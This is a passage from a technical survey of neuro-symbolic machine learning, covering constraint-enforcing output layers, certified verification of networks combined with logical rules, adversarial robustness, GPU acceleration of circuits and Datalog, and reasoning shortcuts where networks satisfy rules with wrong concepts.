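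An independent test was less favourable. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, created artificial classification tasks with random clauses. They compared CCN+, the method behind PiShield's layer for clauses, with a solver that changes as few labels as possible. They also tested a network that receives no rules but predicts the labels one after another, taking the earlier ones into account. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a plain network, in percentage points:

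| Clauses per label | CCN+ | Solver | Sequential network | Violations by the sequential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 | 0.4% |
| 4 | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 0.0% |

Buleshnyi and colleagues attribute CCN+'s weak results to its step-by-step corrections, which may not lead to the nearest permitted prediction. The comparison may favour the solver, because one of their two ways of making the data consistent changes the correct answers to the nearest permitted ones, just as the solver does with predictions. On ROAD-R, making the fewest changes had lowered accuracy.

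The sequential network learned the rules from examples so well that it hardly ever violated them, but it does not guarantee compliance on new inputs. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding a solver, which would combine the best accuracy in the table with guaranteed compliance. With plenty of training data, there is thus little reason to expect a correction layer to improve predictions, and its main benefit is the guarantee.

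### Left or right of an obstacle

A list of linear inequalities that must all hold describes a convex region, which means that every point on a straight line between two permitted points is also permitted. Many safety requirements do not have this form. Suppose a car has to pass an obstacle at a distance of at least one metre, on either side:

```
position ≤ −1   or   position ≥ 1
```

The values −1 and 1 are both permitted, but the car hits the obstacle at 0, halfway between them. A PiShield file can list inequalities but cannot join them with "or".

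*Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) introduced a layer that keeps generated tables within the constraints, even when the allowed region has gaps and separate parts. The layer eliminated all violations, even for generators that often broke the rules, and improved the F1 score by up to 21.4 per cent. In tests by Buleshnyi and colleagues, however, a network with this layer predicted numbers less accurately than a plain network. With more than two clauses per output, preparing the rules timed out, while a solver handled every case.

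Chung and Kousik (2026), in *ShardNet*, developed a layer for networks that control machines. The permitted region consists of several convex parts with flat sides, and the parts can change with the input. In the obstacle example, the layer works as follows:

1. The network proposes a position, such as 0.3.
2. If the position is already permitted, the layer leaves it unchanged.
3. Otherwise, a second network estimates the distance to each part of the region. Here, the distances are 1.3 to the left part and 0.7 to the right.
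4. The layer moves the position to the nearest point of the part that seems closest, in this case 1.

If the second network mistakenly picks the left part, the car passes at −1, a longer detour but just as safe. The guarantee therefore does not depend on how well either network is trained. It requires only that, for every input, at least one part contains a permitted output.

Giunchiglia and colleagues describe MultiplexNet, a 2022 system that could already combine linear inequalities with "or", although Chung and Kousik call the later ShardNet the first architecture that can be trained under hard constraints of this kind. ShardNet's main advance is probably that the region of allowed outputs can depend on the input. This matters for a controller because the safe actions depend on the current situation.

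The tests used a very simple system, an object on a line whose acceleration the network controls. The network had to imitate a given controller while keeping the object within a safe set of positions and speeds. Ordinary training produced almost perfect imitation but many safety violations. An existing method that repairs unsafe networks removed the violations but raised the imitation error to 0.8. ShardNet was safe from the start of training and reached an error of 0.3.

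In a harder test, another trained network defined the safe set, which consisted of thousands of parts. When Chung and Kousik used a verified network, none of 3,000 simulated runs became unsafe. With an unverified network, 0.67 per cent of the runs violated the real safety limits, because the learned set was partly wrong.

ShardNet solves an optimisation problem for each correction, which slows it down. If no safe action exists, it returns nothing, so the machine needs a backup controller. Chung and Kousik have not yet tested it on systems with many dimensions.

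### Permitted but false

The best corrected detector on ROAD-R satisfied all 243 rules but had an average precision of only 31.8 out of 100. The rules permit about 5 million combinations of labels for each object, and normally only one is right.

Buleshnyi and colleagues found a similar gap between consistency and accuracy for numerical outputs. As they made the rules stricter, a plain network's predictions came closer to the correct values but moved further from the permitted region.

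The written rules can also omit obvious truths. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some incorrect labels in the dataset violated it. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) mentions that the labels also violate the requirement that a vehicle cannot be both incoming and outgoing. Developers could restore such rules after correcting the data.

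If the detector mistakes a red light for a green one, adding more rules about the labels won't help. The output is still consistent, as in the earlier example of the light in fog, so the correction layer leaves it unchanged and the car drives on.

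## Verifying a network and its rules as one system

A check has to start from the image to catch a red light that a detector misclassifies as green. In practice, verifiers take one image and determine whether any small change to it, within a set limit, could change the decision the rules produce. If none can, the system is robust on that image.

"Small" usually means that no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount, called ε. There are far too many changed pictures to test one by one, so a proof has to cover all of them at once. Tools for plain neural networks already do this. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) extended the method to systems that apply rules to the probabilities a network outputs. They turn the rules into a circuit, attach it to the network like extra layers, and calculate the range of values the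 combined system can output.

### From rules to a circuit

A circuit computes the probability of a formula using only sums, products and "1 minus". Simply replacing every "or" in the formula with a plus sign can give the wrong probability. If `red_light` has a probability of 0.8 and `pedestrian` 0.6, "`red_light` or `pedestrian`" would get a probability of 1.4, because the sum double-counts the case where both are true.

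Knowledge compilation rewrites the formula until two conditions hold. The branches of an "or" must never be true together, so that their probabilities can be added. The parts of an "and" must have no atoms in common, so that their probabilities can be multiplied, provided the atoms are independent. The stopping rules then become:

```
P(stop) = red + (1 − red) × ped = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92
```

The background section had a less trivial formula, (a or b) and (not b or c), with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. The two brackets share the atom b, so compilation splits the formula into two cases. If b is true, only c still matters, and if b is false, only a does:

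```
P = b × c + (1 − b) × a = 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.475
```

Compiling rules into a circuit is #P-hard, but evaluating the finished circuit takes time proportional to its size (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, *KLay*, 2024). A team therefore compiles its rules once and reuses the circuit for every image, changing only the input probabilities.

### Passing ranges through the system

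Manginas and colleagues cover all permitted pictures at once with interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the calculation with the lowest and highest value it can take. Suppose ε is 0.05 and two pixels have the values 0.45 and 0.15. The first can then lie between 0.40 and 0.50, and the second between 0.10 and 0.20. If a neuron computes twice the first pixel minus the second, its value lies between 2 × 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.60 and 2 × 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.90. The method uses these ranges to calculate those of the next layer, and repeats this up to the network's outputs.

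Say this gives a range of 0.7 to 0.9 for `red_light` and 0.1 to 0.3 for `pedestrian`. The circuit continues the calculation in the same way:

| Part of the circuit | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 − red | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (1 − red) × ped | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| P(stop) | 0.71 | 0.99 |

If the car stops whenever P(stop) is above 0.5, it stops for every permitted picture, and the decision is certified. If the lowest calculated value had been 0.45, the decision would not have been certified, but the car might still have stopped for every permitted picture, because the calculated range can be wider than the true one. A missing certificate therefore doesn't prove that the system is fragile.

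The probabilities still depend on the assumption that the atoms are independent. This certificate would hold without it, since "red light or pedestrian" is at least as probable as a red light alone. The assumption matters more for rules that require two conditions at once. If each condition has a probability of at least 0.72, the probability that both hold is at least 0.518 with independence, but could be as low as 0.44 without it.

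With this method, engineers can export the network and the circuit as one file in ONNX, a standard format for neural networks. Existing verifiers can then process the file almost without modification.

### Where the ranges become too wide

The true range of P(stop) in the example is 0.73 to 0.93. The circuit gives a wider range because `red` occurs in it twice. Its lower bound, 0.71, uses 0.7 for `red` in one place and 0.9 in the other, which no single picture can produce. Larger circuits repeat atoms far more often, so the errors accumulate.

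Ranges also lose the connections between a network's outputs. In their driving example, Manginas and colleagues use one network to detect red lights and stopped cars, and another to choose between braking and accelerating. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of the two actions. The circuit for these rules is:

```
P = brake + accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car)
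```

Suppose `brake` lies between 0.6 and 0.9, `accelerate` between 0.1 and 0.4, `red` between 0.3 and 0.4, and `car` between 0 and 0.1. The circuit gives a range of 0.65 to 1.18, although no probability can exceed 1. The second network's values for `brake` and `accelerate` always add up to 1, so they can't both be high in the same picture. Accounting for this would narrow the range to between 0.82 and 0.97.

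The same thing happens inside the neural network. Every neuron in a layer depends on the same pixels, but the calculation treats the neurons' ranges as unrelated. With many layers, this can make the final range useless.

### What exact ranges would cost

It is possible to avoid the errors that arise in the circuit. No probability in a circuit's formula is ever squared, so if one input changes while the others stay fixed, the result moves along a straight line. The extremes must therefore occur where every input is at one end of its range. For `stop`, there are four such corners:

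| | ped = 0.1 | ped = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| red = 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| red = 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

With n inputs there are 2ⁿ corners. For five handwritten digits, the circuit has 50 inputs, ten per digit, and about 10¹⁵ corners. The extreme corners are obvious for the stopping rules, since a higher probability of any hazard can only raise P(stop), but in general increasing an input can raise the result in one case and lower it in another.

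If the formula isn't compiled beforehand, each corner also needs its own weighted model count. The published version of *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) proves that a yes-or-no version of this problem is NP^PP-complete. Roughly, the problem would still be as hard as the search problems in NP even if a computer could answer any counting problem in a single step. An algorithm exists, unlike for some questions about graph networks, but nobody expects one that is fast for every formula.

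Even a search through all the corners is exact only for the circuit, because it treats every combination of values within the ranges as a possible network output, including combinations that no picture produces.

### Digits and dashcam pictures

Manginas and colleagues first tested their method on sums of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. A four-layer network classifies each digit with 98 per cent accuracy, and a circuit computes the probability of each possible sum. A case counts as certified if the lowest probability of the correct sum is above the highest probability of every other sum.

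For comparison, they used the same ranges for the network but had Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, find the exact extremes of the circuit. With ε at 0.001, the results were almost the same:

| Digits | Range for the correct sum, intervals | Range, Gurobi | Certified, intervals | Certified, Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871–0.982 | 0.871–0.981 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815–0.974 | 0.815–0.972 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
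| 4 | 0.763–0.965 | 0.764–0.962 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 0.716–0.958 | 0.731–0.928 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

(The ranges are averages over the test cases.)

Part of the decline is due to ordinary reading errors, because a verifier can't certify a sum that the network gets wrong. With 98 per cent accuracy per digit, the network reads two digits correctly about 96 per cent of the time and five digits about 90 per cent.

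Gurobi's running time grew exponentially faster than the interval method's, even though Gurobi could use up to 1,024 processor threads and the interval method ran on one. With five or six digits and an ε of 0.01, Gurobi finished no cases in 72 hours. With six digits and an ε of 0.001, it finished fewer than 5 per cent. Marabou, an exact verifier used in most earlier work on neuro-symbolic verification, could not process the circuit and took an average of 314 seconds per picture to check the digit network alone. Exact verification was therefore hardly worth the computing time for these sums.

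The second test used dashcam pictures from ROAD-R and the two driving rules above. Both networks have six layers, and each picture consists of 230,400 numbers. The researchers kept only frames in which the real driver had followed the rules, which left 3,143 pictures, a fifth of them for testing. On the test pictures, the detector was 97.2 per cent accurate and the network that chooses the action 96.3 per cent. A picture counted as certified if the probability that the rules hold stayed above 0.5:

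| ε | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 96.8% | 92.7% | 82.6% | 6.2% | 0% |

Each check took about 0.09 seconds, whatever the value of ε, which is impressively fast for networks of this size. But the permitted changes are tiny. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 256 steps. If the researchers scaled the values to run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step is about 0.004, four times the largest change in the table. The certificates would then cover hardly any other picture that the camera could record, and they would not cover the same street in fog.

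The rules here are simple enough that replacing the intervals with Gurobi made almost no difference, so the wide ranges must come mostly from the networks. Manginas and colleagues suggest using tighter methods to calculate the ranges and training networks in a way that keeps their ranges narrow.

A certificate in this test also doesn't guarantee that the car stops at a red light. Suppose the detector misses the light and gives both `red` and `car` a value of 0.05, while the other network gives `accelerate` 0.95. The rules then hold with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.91, and the car drives on. As with the correction layers, the check establishes only that the two networks agree. For a picture labelled as showing a red light, engineers could instead verify that `brake` stays above 0.5. That guarantee would be more useful, but it would cover only the network that chooses the action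 and wouldn't involve the rules.

### Do rules make a system harder to fool?

Attacks can test much larger changes than these proofs cover. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, attacked systems with and without rules on six tasks. They used Scallop, a differentiable language based on Datalog, for the rules. Scallop saves time by calculating with only the k most probable proofs of each conclusion, where a proof is a set of facts from which the conclusion follows. The purely neural systems read the input with the same kind of network, but either used trained layers in place of the Scallop program or predicted the answer directly.

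The attacker knows the whole system, including its rules, and uses gradients to find a small change to the input that produces a wrong answer. The table gives the accuracy without an attack and the share of that accuracy lost under attack. Scallop used three proofs in each case.

| Task | Accuracy, neural | Accuracy, with rules | Lost to attack, neural | Lost to attack, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
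| Sum of 2 digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Sum of 3 digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Sum of 5 digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% |
| Number of 3s and 4s among 5 digits | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Leaves | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| Dots joined by a line (Pathfinder) | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% |

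Rules clearly helped with arithmetic. The sum of five digits exaggerates the benefit because the neural system never learned that task properly. Counting 3s and 4s is a fair comparison, and on that task the attack did less than a third as much damage to the system with rules as to the neural one. On the same task, the system with rules lost 14.5 per cent of its accuracy under ordinary disturbances such as fog and blur, while the neural system lost 27.8 per cent.

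The losses on the sums suggest why. If an attack can make the network misread about 2.2 per cent of digits, independently of one another, the chance of at least one misreading is 4.4 per cent for two digits, 6.5 for three and 10.5 for five. These figures almost exactly match the losses of the system with rules. An attacker can't make the program add incorrectly, so they have to fool the digit reader. In the neural system, they can also exploit the layers that learned to add.

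On CIFAR-10, the rules identify each class by a list of features. A dog is an animal and a mammal, a cat also has retractable claws, and a deer differs from a horse only in having antlers. An attacker needs to change only one feature to get a cat classified as a dog, so the rules offer little protection. Some features are also invisible in many pictures, such as a cat's claws or the wheels of an aeroplane in flight. (The paper states that the neural system remained more accurate under attack, but the paper's own table gives it an accuracy of about 2 per cent, against 4 per cent for the system with rules shown above.) For leaves, the rules used visible features such as shape and texture, but the attack still did more damage with the rules than without them.

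In Pathfinder, the task is to decide whether a dashed line connects two dots. The network was supposed to predict where the dots are and which neighbouring points are connected, so that the rules could search for a path. When Richards and colleagues plotted its predictions, they found it had learned to draw the same small circuit in every picture and switch a single dot on or off to signal the answer. The system with rules was as accurate as the neural one, but it lost nearly all of that accuracy under the attack. Because the predicted facts were readable, the researchers could see what had gone wrong, which the accuracy alone would not have revealed.

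Adding rules did not reliably reduce the need for training data either. With 5 per cent of the data, the system with rules added three digits with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 18 per cent for the neural system. On CIFAR-10, the neural system did better, with 41 per cent against 30.

Attacks can overestimate a system's robustness because they may miss errors, while certification can underestimate it because it may fail for a system that is in fact robust. For the sum of two digits, the gap is wide. The system with rules still gave the right answer in 94 per cent of cases when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.03. Manginas and colleagues certified 90.6 per cent of cases, but only for changes a thirtieth of that size. The two teams used different networks, so this is only a rough comparison.

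### Circuits with a million nodes

A verifier can process a circuit only if the circuit can be compiled, and in the worst case a circuit's size grows exponentially with the size of its formula. Maene and colleagues report circuit sizes for adding two numbers made up of handwritten digits. The circuit has 776 nodes when each number has one digit, 12,660 with two digits and 1,015,867 with three.

Large circuits are hard to run efficiently on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast when they can do thousands of identical operations at once. Each node connects to only a few others, in no regular pattern. Many programs therefore evaluate the nodes one by one on an ordinary processor, and some researchers had concluded that GPUs were unsuitable for circuits.

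KLay sorts a circuit's nodes into layers of sums and layers of products. If a node takes a value from several layers down, KLay adds nodes that pass the value upwards, so that each layer depends only on the one directly below it. It also merges identical parts of the circuit. A GPU can then compute a whole layer at once with operations that common machine learning libraries provide.

Maene and colleagues measured the time for one training step on 128 examples, using an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU and an Intel i9-13900K processor. The times are in milliseconds:

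| Circuit | Nodes before KLay | One by one, processor | KLay, processor | KLay, GPU | Neural network, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 2,408 | 17.4 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Paths on a 4 × 4 grid | 6,610 | 46.1 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Hierarchy of labels | 9,730 | 127 | 1.41 | 1.03 | 0.20 |
| Paths on a 12 × 12 game map | 1,110,234 | 11,485 | 18.6 | 1.59 | 2.80 |

On the largest circuit, KLay on a GPU is about 7,200 times as fast as the one-by-one method on a CPU. The layers alone make the calculation about 620 times as fast on the same CPU, and the GPU adds a factor of 12. The gain is this large partly because the baseline is slow, since it evaluates every node separately in PyTorch, a machine learning library. KLay is still more than ten times as fast as an efficient C program on large random circuits. With KLay, the circuit for the game map takes less time than the neural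 network that feeds it.

Within DeepProbLog, KLay reduced the time for one pass through the training data for single-digit addition from 242 seconds to 1.3. With two digits per number, KLay took 1.25 seconds to compute the exact result, while Scallop took 601 seconds to approximate it. KLay only speeds up circuits that have already been compiled, so it doesn't help when the rules are too complex to compile.

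### Datalog on a graphics processor

Some systems avoid compilation and derive facts by forward chaining. *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) moves this kind of inference to the GPU and runs existing Scallop programs without changes. It stores only the facts it has derived, whereas ∂ILP reserves memory for every possible atom. In each round, Lobster applies the rules only to combinations that include a fact from the previous round.

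On eight applications, Lobster was on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop, which runs on CPUs, and in the best case more than 100 times as fast. Most tests used an RTX 2080 Ti GPU in a machine with two 20-core CPUs, but finding all connections in large graphs required an A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Other baselines included ProbLog, which calculates exact probabilities, a harder task.

A faster rule engine doesn't always make training much faster. For Pathfinder, the total time fell only from 41 hours to 32, presumably because the neural network takes up much of the remaining time. Biberstein and colleagues cite an accuracy of 87 per cent for Scallop on this task, compared with the 73 per cent that Richards and colleagues measured with a different network.

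### What approximation gives up

Lobster is fast partly because it keeps only the most probable proof of each conclusion. Suppose the car must stop for a red light, a pedestrian or a stopped car, and the network gives each a probability of 0.4. If they are independent, the probability that at least one is present is 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. Lobster gives 0.4 because it considers only one of the three proofs, so with a threshold of 0.5 the car would not stop.

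Biberstein and colleagues found that one proof is enough for most practical applications. Richards and colleagues saw almost no difference when they reduced Scallop to a single proof after training. This is expected when the network is confident and one proof has nearly all the probability. The approximation is worst when several hazards are each uncertain, which is also when the correct value matters most for a car.

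Stopping compilation early and using the unfinished circuit also saves time. In AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), Lucile Dierckx, Alexandre Dubray and Siegfried Nijssen warn that such a circuit can give an accurate probability and still push training in the wrong direction. For example, let `red_light` be 0.9 and `pedestrian` 0.05, and suppose the unfinished circuit covers only the case "red light, no pedestrian". It gives `stop` a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, close to the true 0.905. But in this circuit, P(stop) rises when `pedestrian` falls, so training the network to stop would teach it to overlook pedestrians.

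Their system, LUBAC, builds a second circuit from the cases the search has already found to violate the formula. Subtracting the probability of these cases from 1 gives an upper limit on the formula's probability, and the first circuit gives a lower limit. Using both circuits limits how far the gradient can be from the true one, with almost no extra computation. The limits can still be loose, and the researchers tested LUBAC only on learning the parameters of Bayesian networks, without a neural network. The NeSySCALE project also aims to replace exact weighted model counting with approximations that have a guaranteed limit on their error, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects.

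Whether an approximation is useful for verification depends on the direction of its error. A system that keeps only some of the proofs or cases for `stop` can underestimate the probability but never overestimate it. If a verifier shows that the estimate stays above 0.5, the exact value must too. But an underestimate cannot establish a requirement such as "the probability of a crash stays below 5 per cent". For that, the verifier needs an upper limit like the one from LUBAC's second circuit.

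## Constraints satisfied for the wrong reasons

Calculating the probability of `stop` exactly does not ensure that the symbol `red_light` means "red light", because rules only connect symbols with one another. A network that learns its concepts only from the final decisions can associate the wrong meanings with these symbols and still get every decision right.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, illustrate this with a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. The training pictures have the labels "stop" and "go", but no labels for lights or people. Suppose the network learns to report every pedestrian as a red light. Developers then reuse it in an ambulance, and add a rule that an ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency:

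| On the street | Network reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | drives | drives |
| red light | `red_light` | stops | drives |
| pedestrian | `red_light` | stops | drives at the pedestrian |
| both | `red_light` | stops | drives at the pedestrian |

The car makes no mistakes, so its training loss is already at its minimum, and more pictures of the same kind would not change the network. The ambulance's rules are also correct and still require it to stop for pedestrians, but the network never labels anything as a pedestrian.

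The Pathfinder network in the previous section, which signalled its answer with a single dot, had a similar fault.

### Digits in reverse order

An early case comes from ∂ILP, in a series of experiments in which training also decided which symbol each picture should activate.

When the task was to recognise whether one digit is the predecessor of another, the system learned to read each digit n as 9 − n. A picture of a 7 became the symbol 2, and a 6 became 3. The background facts contained only the successor relation, but 3 is the successor of 2, so the system could use "successor" to compute "predecessor". The answers were right, but the printed rule appeared to compute the opposite relation.

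In another task, the system had to tell whether two digits were the same, and it sometimes swapped 1 and 2. Any consistent renaming of the digits solves that task. When it only had to recognise zeros, it read zeros correctly but did not distinguish the other digits from one another, because the task did not require it to.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. Ordinary reading errors are excluded because they raise the loss, and further training can reduce them.

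To count shortcuts, they assume that the picture always reveals the true concepts and that the concepts determine the label. A reading α assigns a set of reported concepts to each true situation g. If β gives the label that follows from the rules, the number of perfect readings is:

```
number of α for which β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data
```

One of these readings is correct, and the others are shortcuts.

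The car can face four situations. Only "nothing" leads to "go", so the network has to report it correctly. The other three all lead to "stop", so the network can report each of them as any of the three. That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 perfect readings, of which 26 are shortcuts. With 15 of the 27, the ambulance would drive at a pedestrian in at least one situation.

Several changes to the training reduce these numbers:

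| Change | Perfect readings | Readings that endanger pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27 | 15 |
| concept labels for "pedestrian, no red light" | 9 | 3 |
| the network must be able to reconstruct the picture | 6 | 4 |
| "stop" and "go" labels for the ambulance as well | 4 | 0 |
| a separate detector for each concept | 1 | 0 |

Reconstruction requires a second network to rebuild the picture from the reported concepts and from details such as style, which it receives separately. Different situations then need different reports, so the first network can't call everything a red light. But it can still consistently swap "red light" and "pedestrian", because the second network can learn the swapped meanings. Most of the remaining readings are therefore dangerous.

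The ambulance labels help more because the two vehicles behave differently at a red light. In the three remaining shortcuts, the network always reports pedestrians correctly and can misreport the light only when a pedestrian is present, when neither vehicle's decision depends on the light.

When the light and pedestrians have separate detectors, each detector's report depends only on its own object. Only one interpretation then fits the data perfectly, provided the data include an empty street, a red light alone and a pedestrian alone. If every pedestrian in the recordings crossed at a red light, a detector that never reports pedestrians also fits perfectly. That shortcut endangers people even without an ambulance, because the car will not stop for a pedestrian who crosses at a green light.

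The number of shortcuts depends more on the rules, the situations in the data, the training loss and the design of the network than on the kind of logic. Marconato and colleagues prove that DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) share the shortcuts in which the network always reports the same concepts for a given situation. All three methods give a perfect score to any concepts that lead to the right label.

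### High scores with the wrong digits

Complete data do not prevent shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained networks to add two handwritten digits, using all 100 possible pairs, and kept 30 nearly perfect runs of each method. Shortcuts affected 97 per cent of the runs with DeepProbLog, 83 per cent with the semantic loss and all of those with LTN. None of the runs had a shortcut when the same network had to read each digit separately. The sum of two equal digits then determines how the network must read them, because only 3, for example, gives 6 when added to itself.

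Reading the digits separately did not rule out shortcuts when pairs were missing. In the MNIST-EvenOdd test, the training data contain only 16 of the 100 pairs, and the digits in each pair are both even or both odd. One shortcut shifts every digit by five, so that 4 becomes 9, 8 becomes 3 and 1 becomes 6. The network then reads 4 + 8 as 9 + 3, which is also 12. But it would read 4 + 1, a pair missing from the data, as 9 + 6 and answer 15 instead of 5.

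The table gives F1 scores in per cent for the sums and for the digits being added. The entropy term rewards the network for using all ten digits about equally often. The concept labels covered only the digits 4 and 9.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog, sums | DeepProbLog, digits | Semantic loss, sums | Semantic loss, digits | LTN, sums | LTN, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
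| reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| entropy | 98.1 | 0.1 | 99.4 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| concept labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| concept labels and entropy | 91.9 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| all three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

Random guessing would score about 10 per cent on the digits. A score near zero means the network had learned a consistent but wrong way of labelling them, such as shifting every digit by five.

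In theory, labels for 4 and 9 should have been enough. If 4 means 4, then 8 must mean 8 because their sum is 12, and the other even digits follow in the same way. Yet the labels did not help DeepProbLog and LTN until the researchers added the entropy term. The count identifies the perfect solutions, but gradient descent can get stuck before it reaches one.

Training on two tasks at once worked for all three methods. In another test, the data contained only the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. When the only labels were sums, the F1 score for the digits was zero. One shortcut maps 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 0, 1 and 4, which gives the right sums but the wrong products. Labelling both sums and products raised the score for the digits to between 98.3 and 99.8 per cent. But developers need a second task that depends on the same concepts in a different way.

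### Concepts on real roads

BDD-OIA is a collection of real driving scenes with labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and 21 concepts, such as an obstacle or a green light. Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog because it guarantees that the predictions comply with the rules. They also tested a neural network that learned from concept labels and used no rules. These are the F1 scores in per cent:

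| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| with entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| with concept labels and entropy | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| concepts learned from labels first, then fixed | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| neural network with concept labels, no rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Without concept labels, DeepProbLog predicted the actions about as well as any other system in the table but was by far the worst at identifying the concepts. For some actions, it predicted the same concepts for every situation that led to that action. The rules for moving forward and stopping easily allow this, because the number of ways to map situations to concepts and still get every action right has almost 700 digits.

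Shortcuts probably explain only part of the low concept score. Even networks trained directly on the concept labels reached only about 60 per cent, so the concepts are hard to recognise or the labels are poor. For left turns, the researchers found many scenes where annotators had marked the necessary concepts as absent.

Concept labels lowered DeepProbLog's score on action prediction by about three percentage points. A team that compares systems only by how well they predict actions would therefore choose the version trained without the labels, even though its concepts are worse.

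Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, collected such tests in rsbench, a package that also measures concept quality. They call obtaining good concepts a "far-from-solved problem" for both neural and neuro-symbolic models.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports that reconstruction and entropy fail on the harder tasks in rsbench, and that labelling many examples is expensive. It proposes networks based on prototypes, which are typical examples of each concept. This greatly reduces the number of shortcuts if pictures of the same concept form clusters in the network's internal representation. A street scene with a pedestrian and a red light belongs to two concepts at once, so that assumption needs checking before the method is used in a car.

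In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) instead change how the rules connect to the network. They put rules and constraints into a single matrix and conclude that such design choices are critical for avoiding shortcuts. The result for separately read digits supports this.

### Checking the rules before training

Developers can look for shortcuts before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino treat the meaning of each network output as an unknown and the rules as equations. If a solver finds only the intended solution, the rules determine what each output means.

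Their first example has four kinds of picture, meant to represent 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only rules are that the first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Even if each number can be used only once, there are eight solutions. Labelling the second picture as 1 forces the third to be 2 and leaves two solutions. Labelling the first picture as well leaves only one.

Checking only whether pairs of concepts can be swapped can miss some shortcuts. Suppose a network learns the colours of a traffic light from film, with the rules that green follows red, amber follows green and red follows amber. Swapping two colours breaks the rules, but the network can call red "green", green "amber" and amber "red" without breaking any, a shortcut that one correct label removes.

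The researchers used clingo, a solver for answer set programs, on eight tasks from rsbench. When it found shortcuts, a repair procedure fixed the meaning of one output at a time until only the intended solution was left. The solver stopped counting at 10,000:

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each meaning occurs once | Meanings fixed by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
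| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (3D objects) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

(For MNIST-EvenOdd, Marconato and colleagues had counted 49 perfect readings, but their equations have only 36 solutions, which agrees with the solver's 35 shortcuts. The last one-to-one shortcut is the shift by five.)

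Each search took about half a second or less, but larger problems may take longer because deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. For CLE4EVR, choosing the outputs at random succeeded in 80 per cent of runs, after fixing about seven of the eight meanings.

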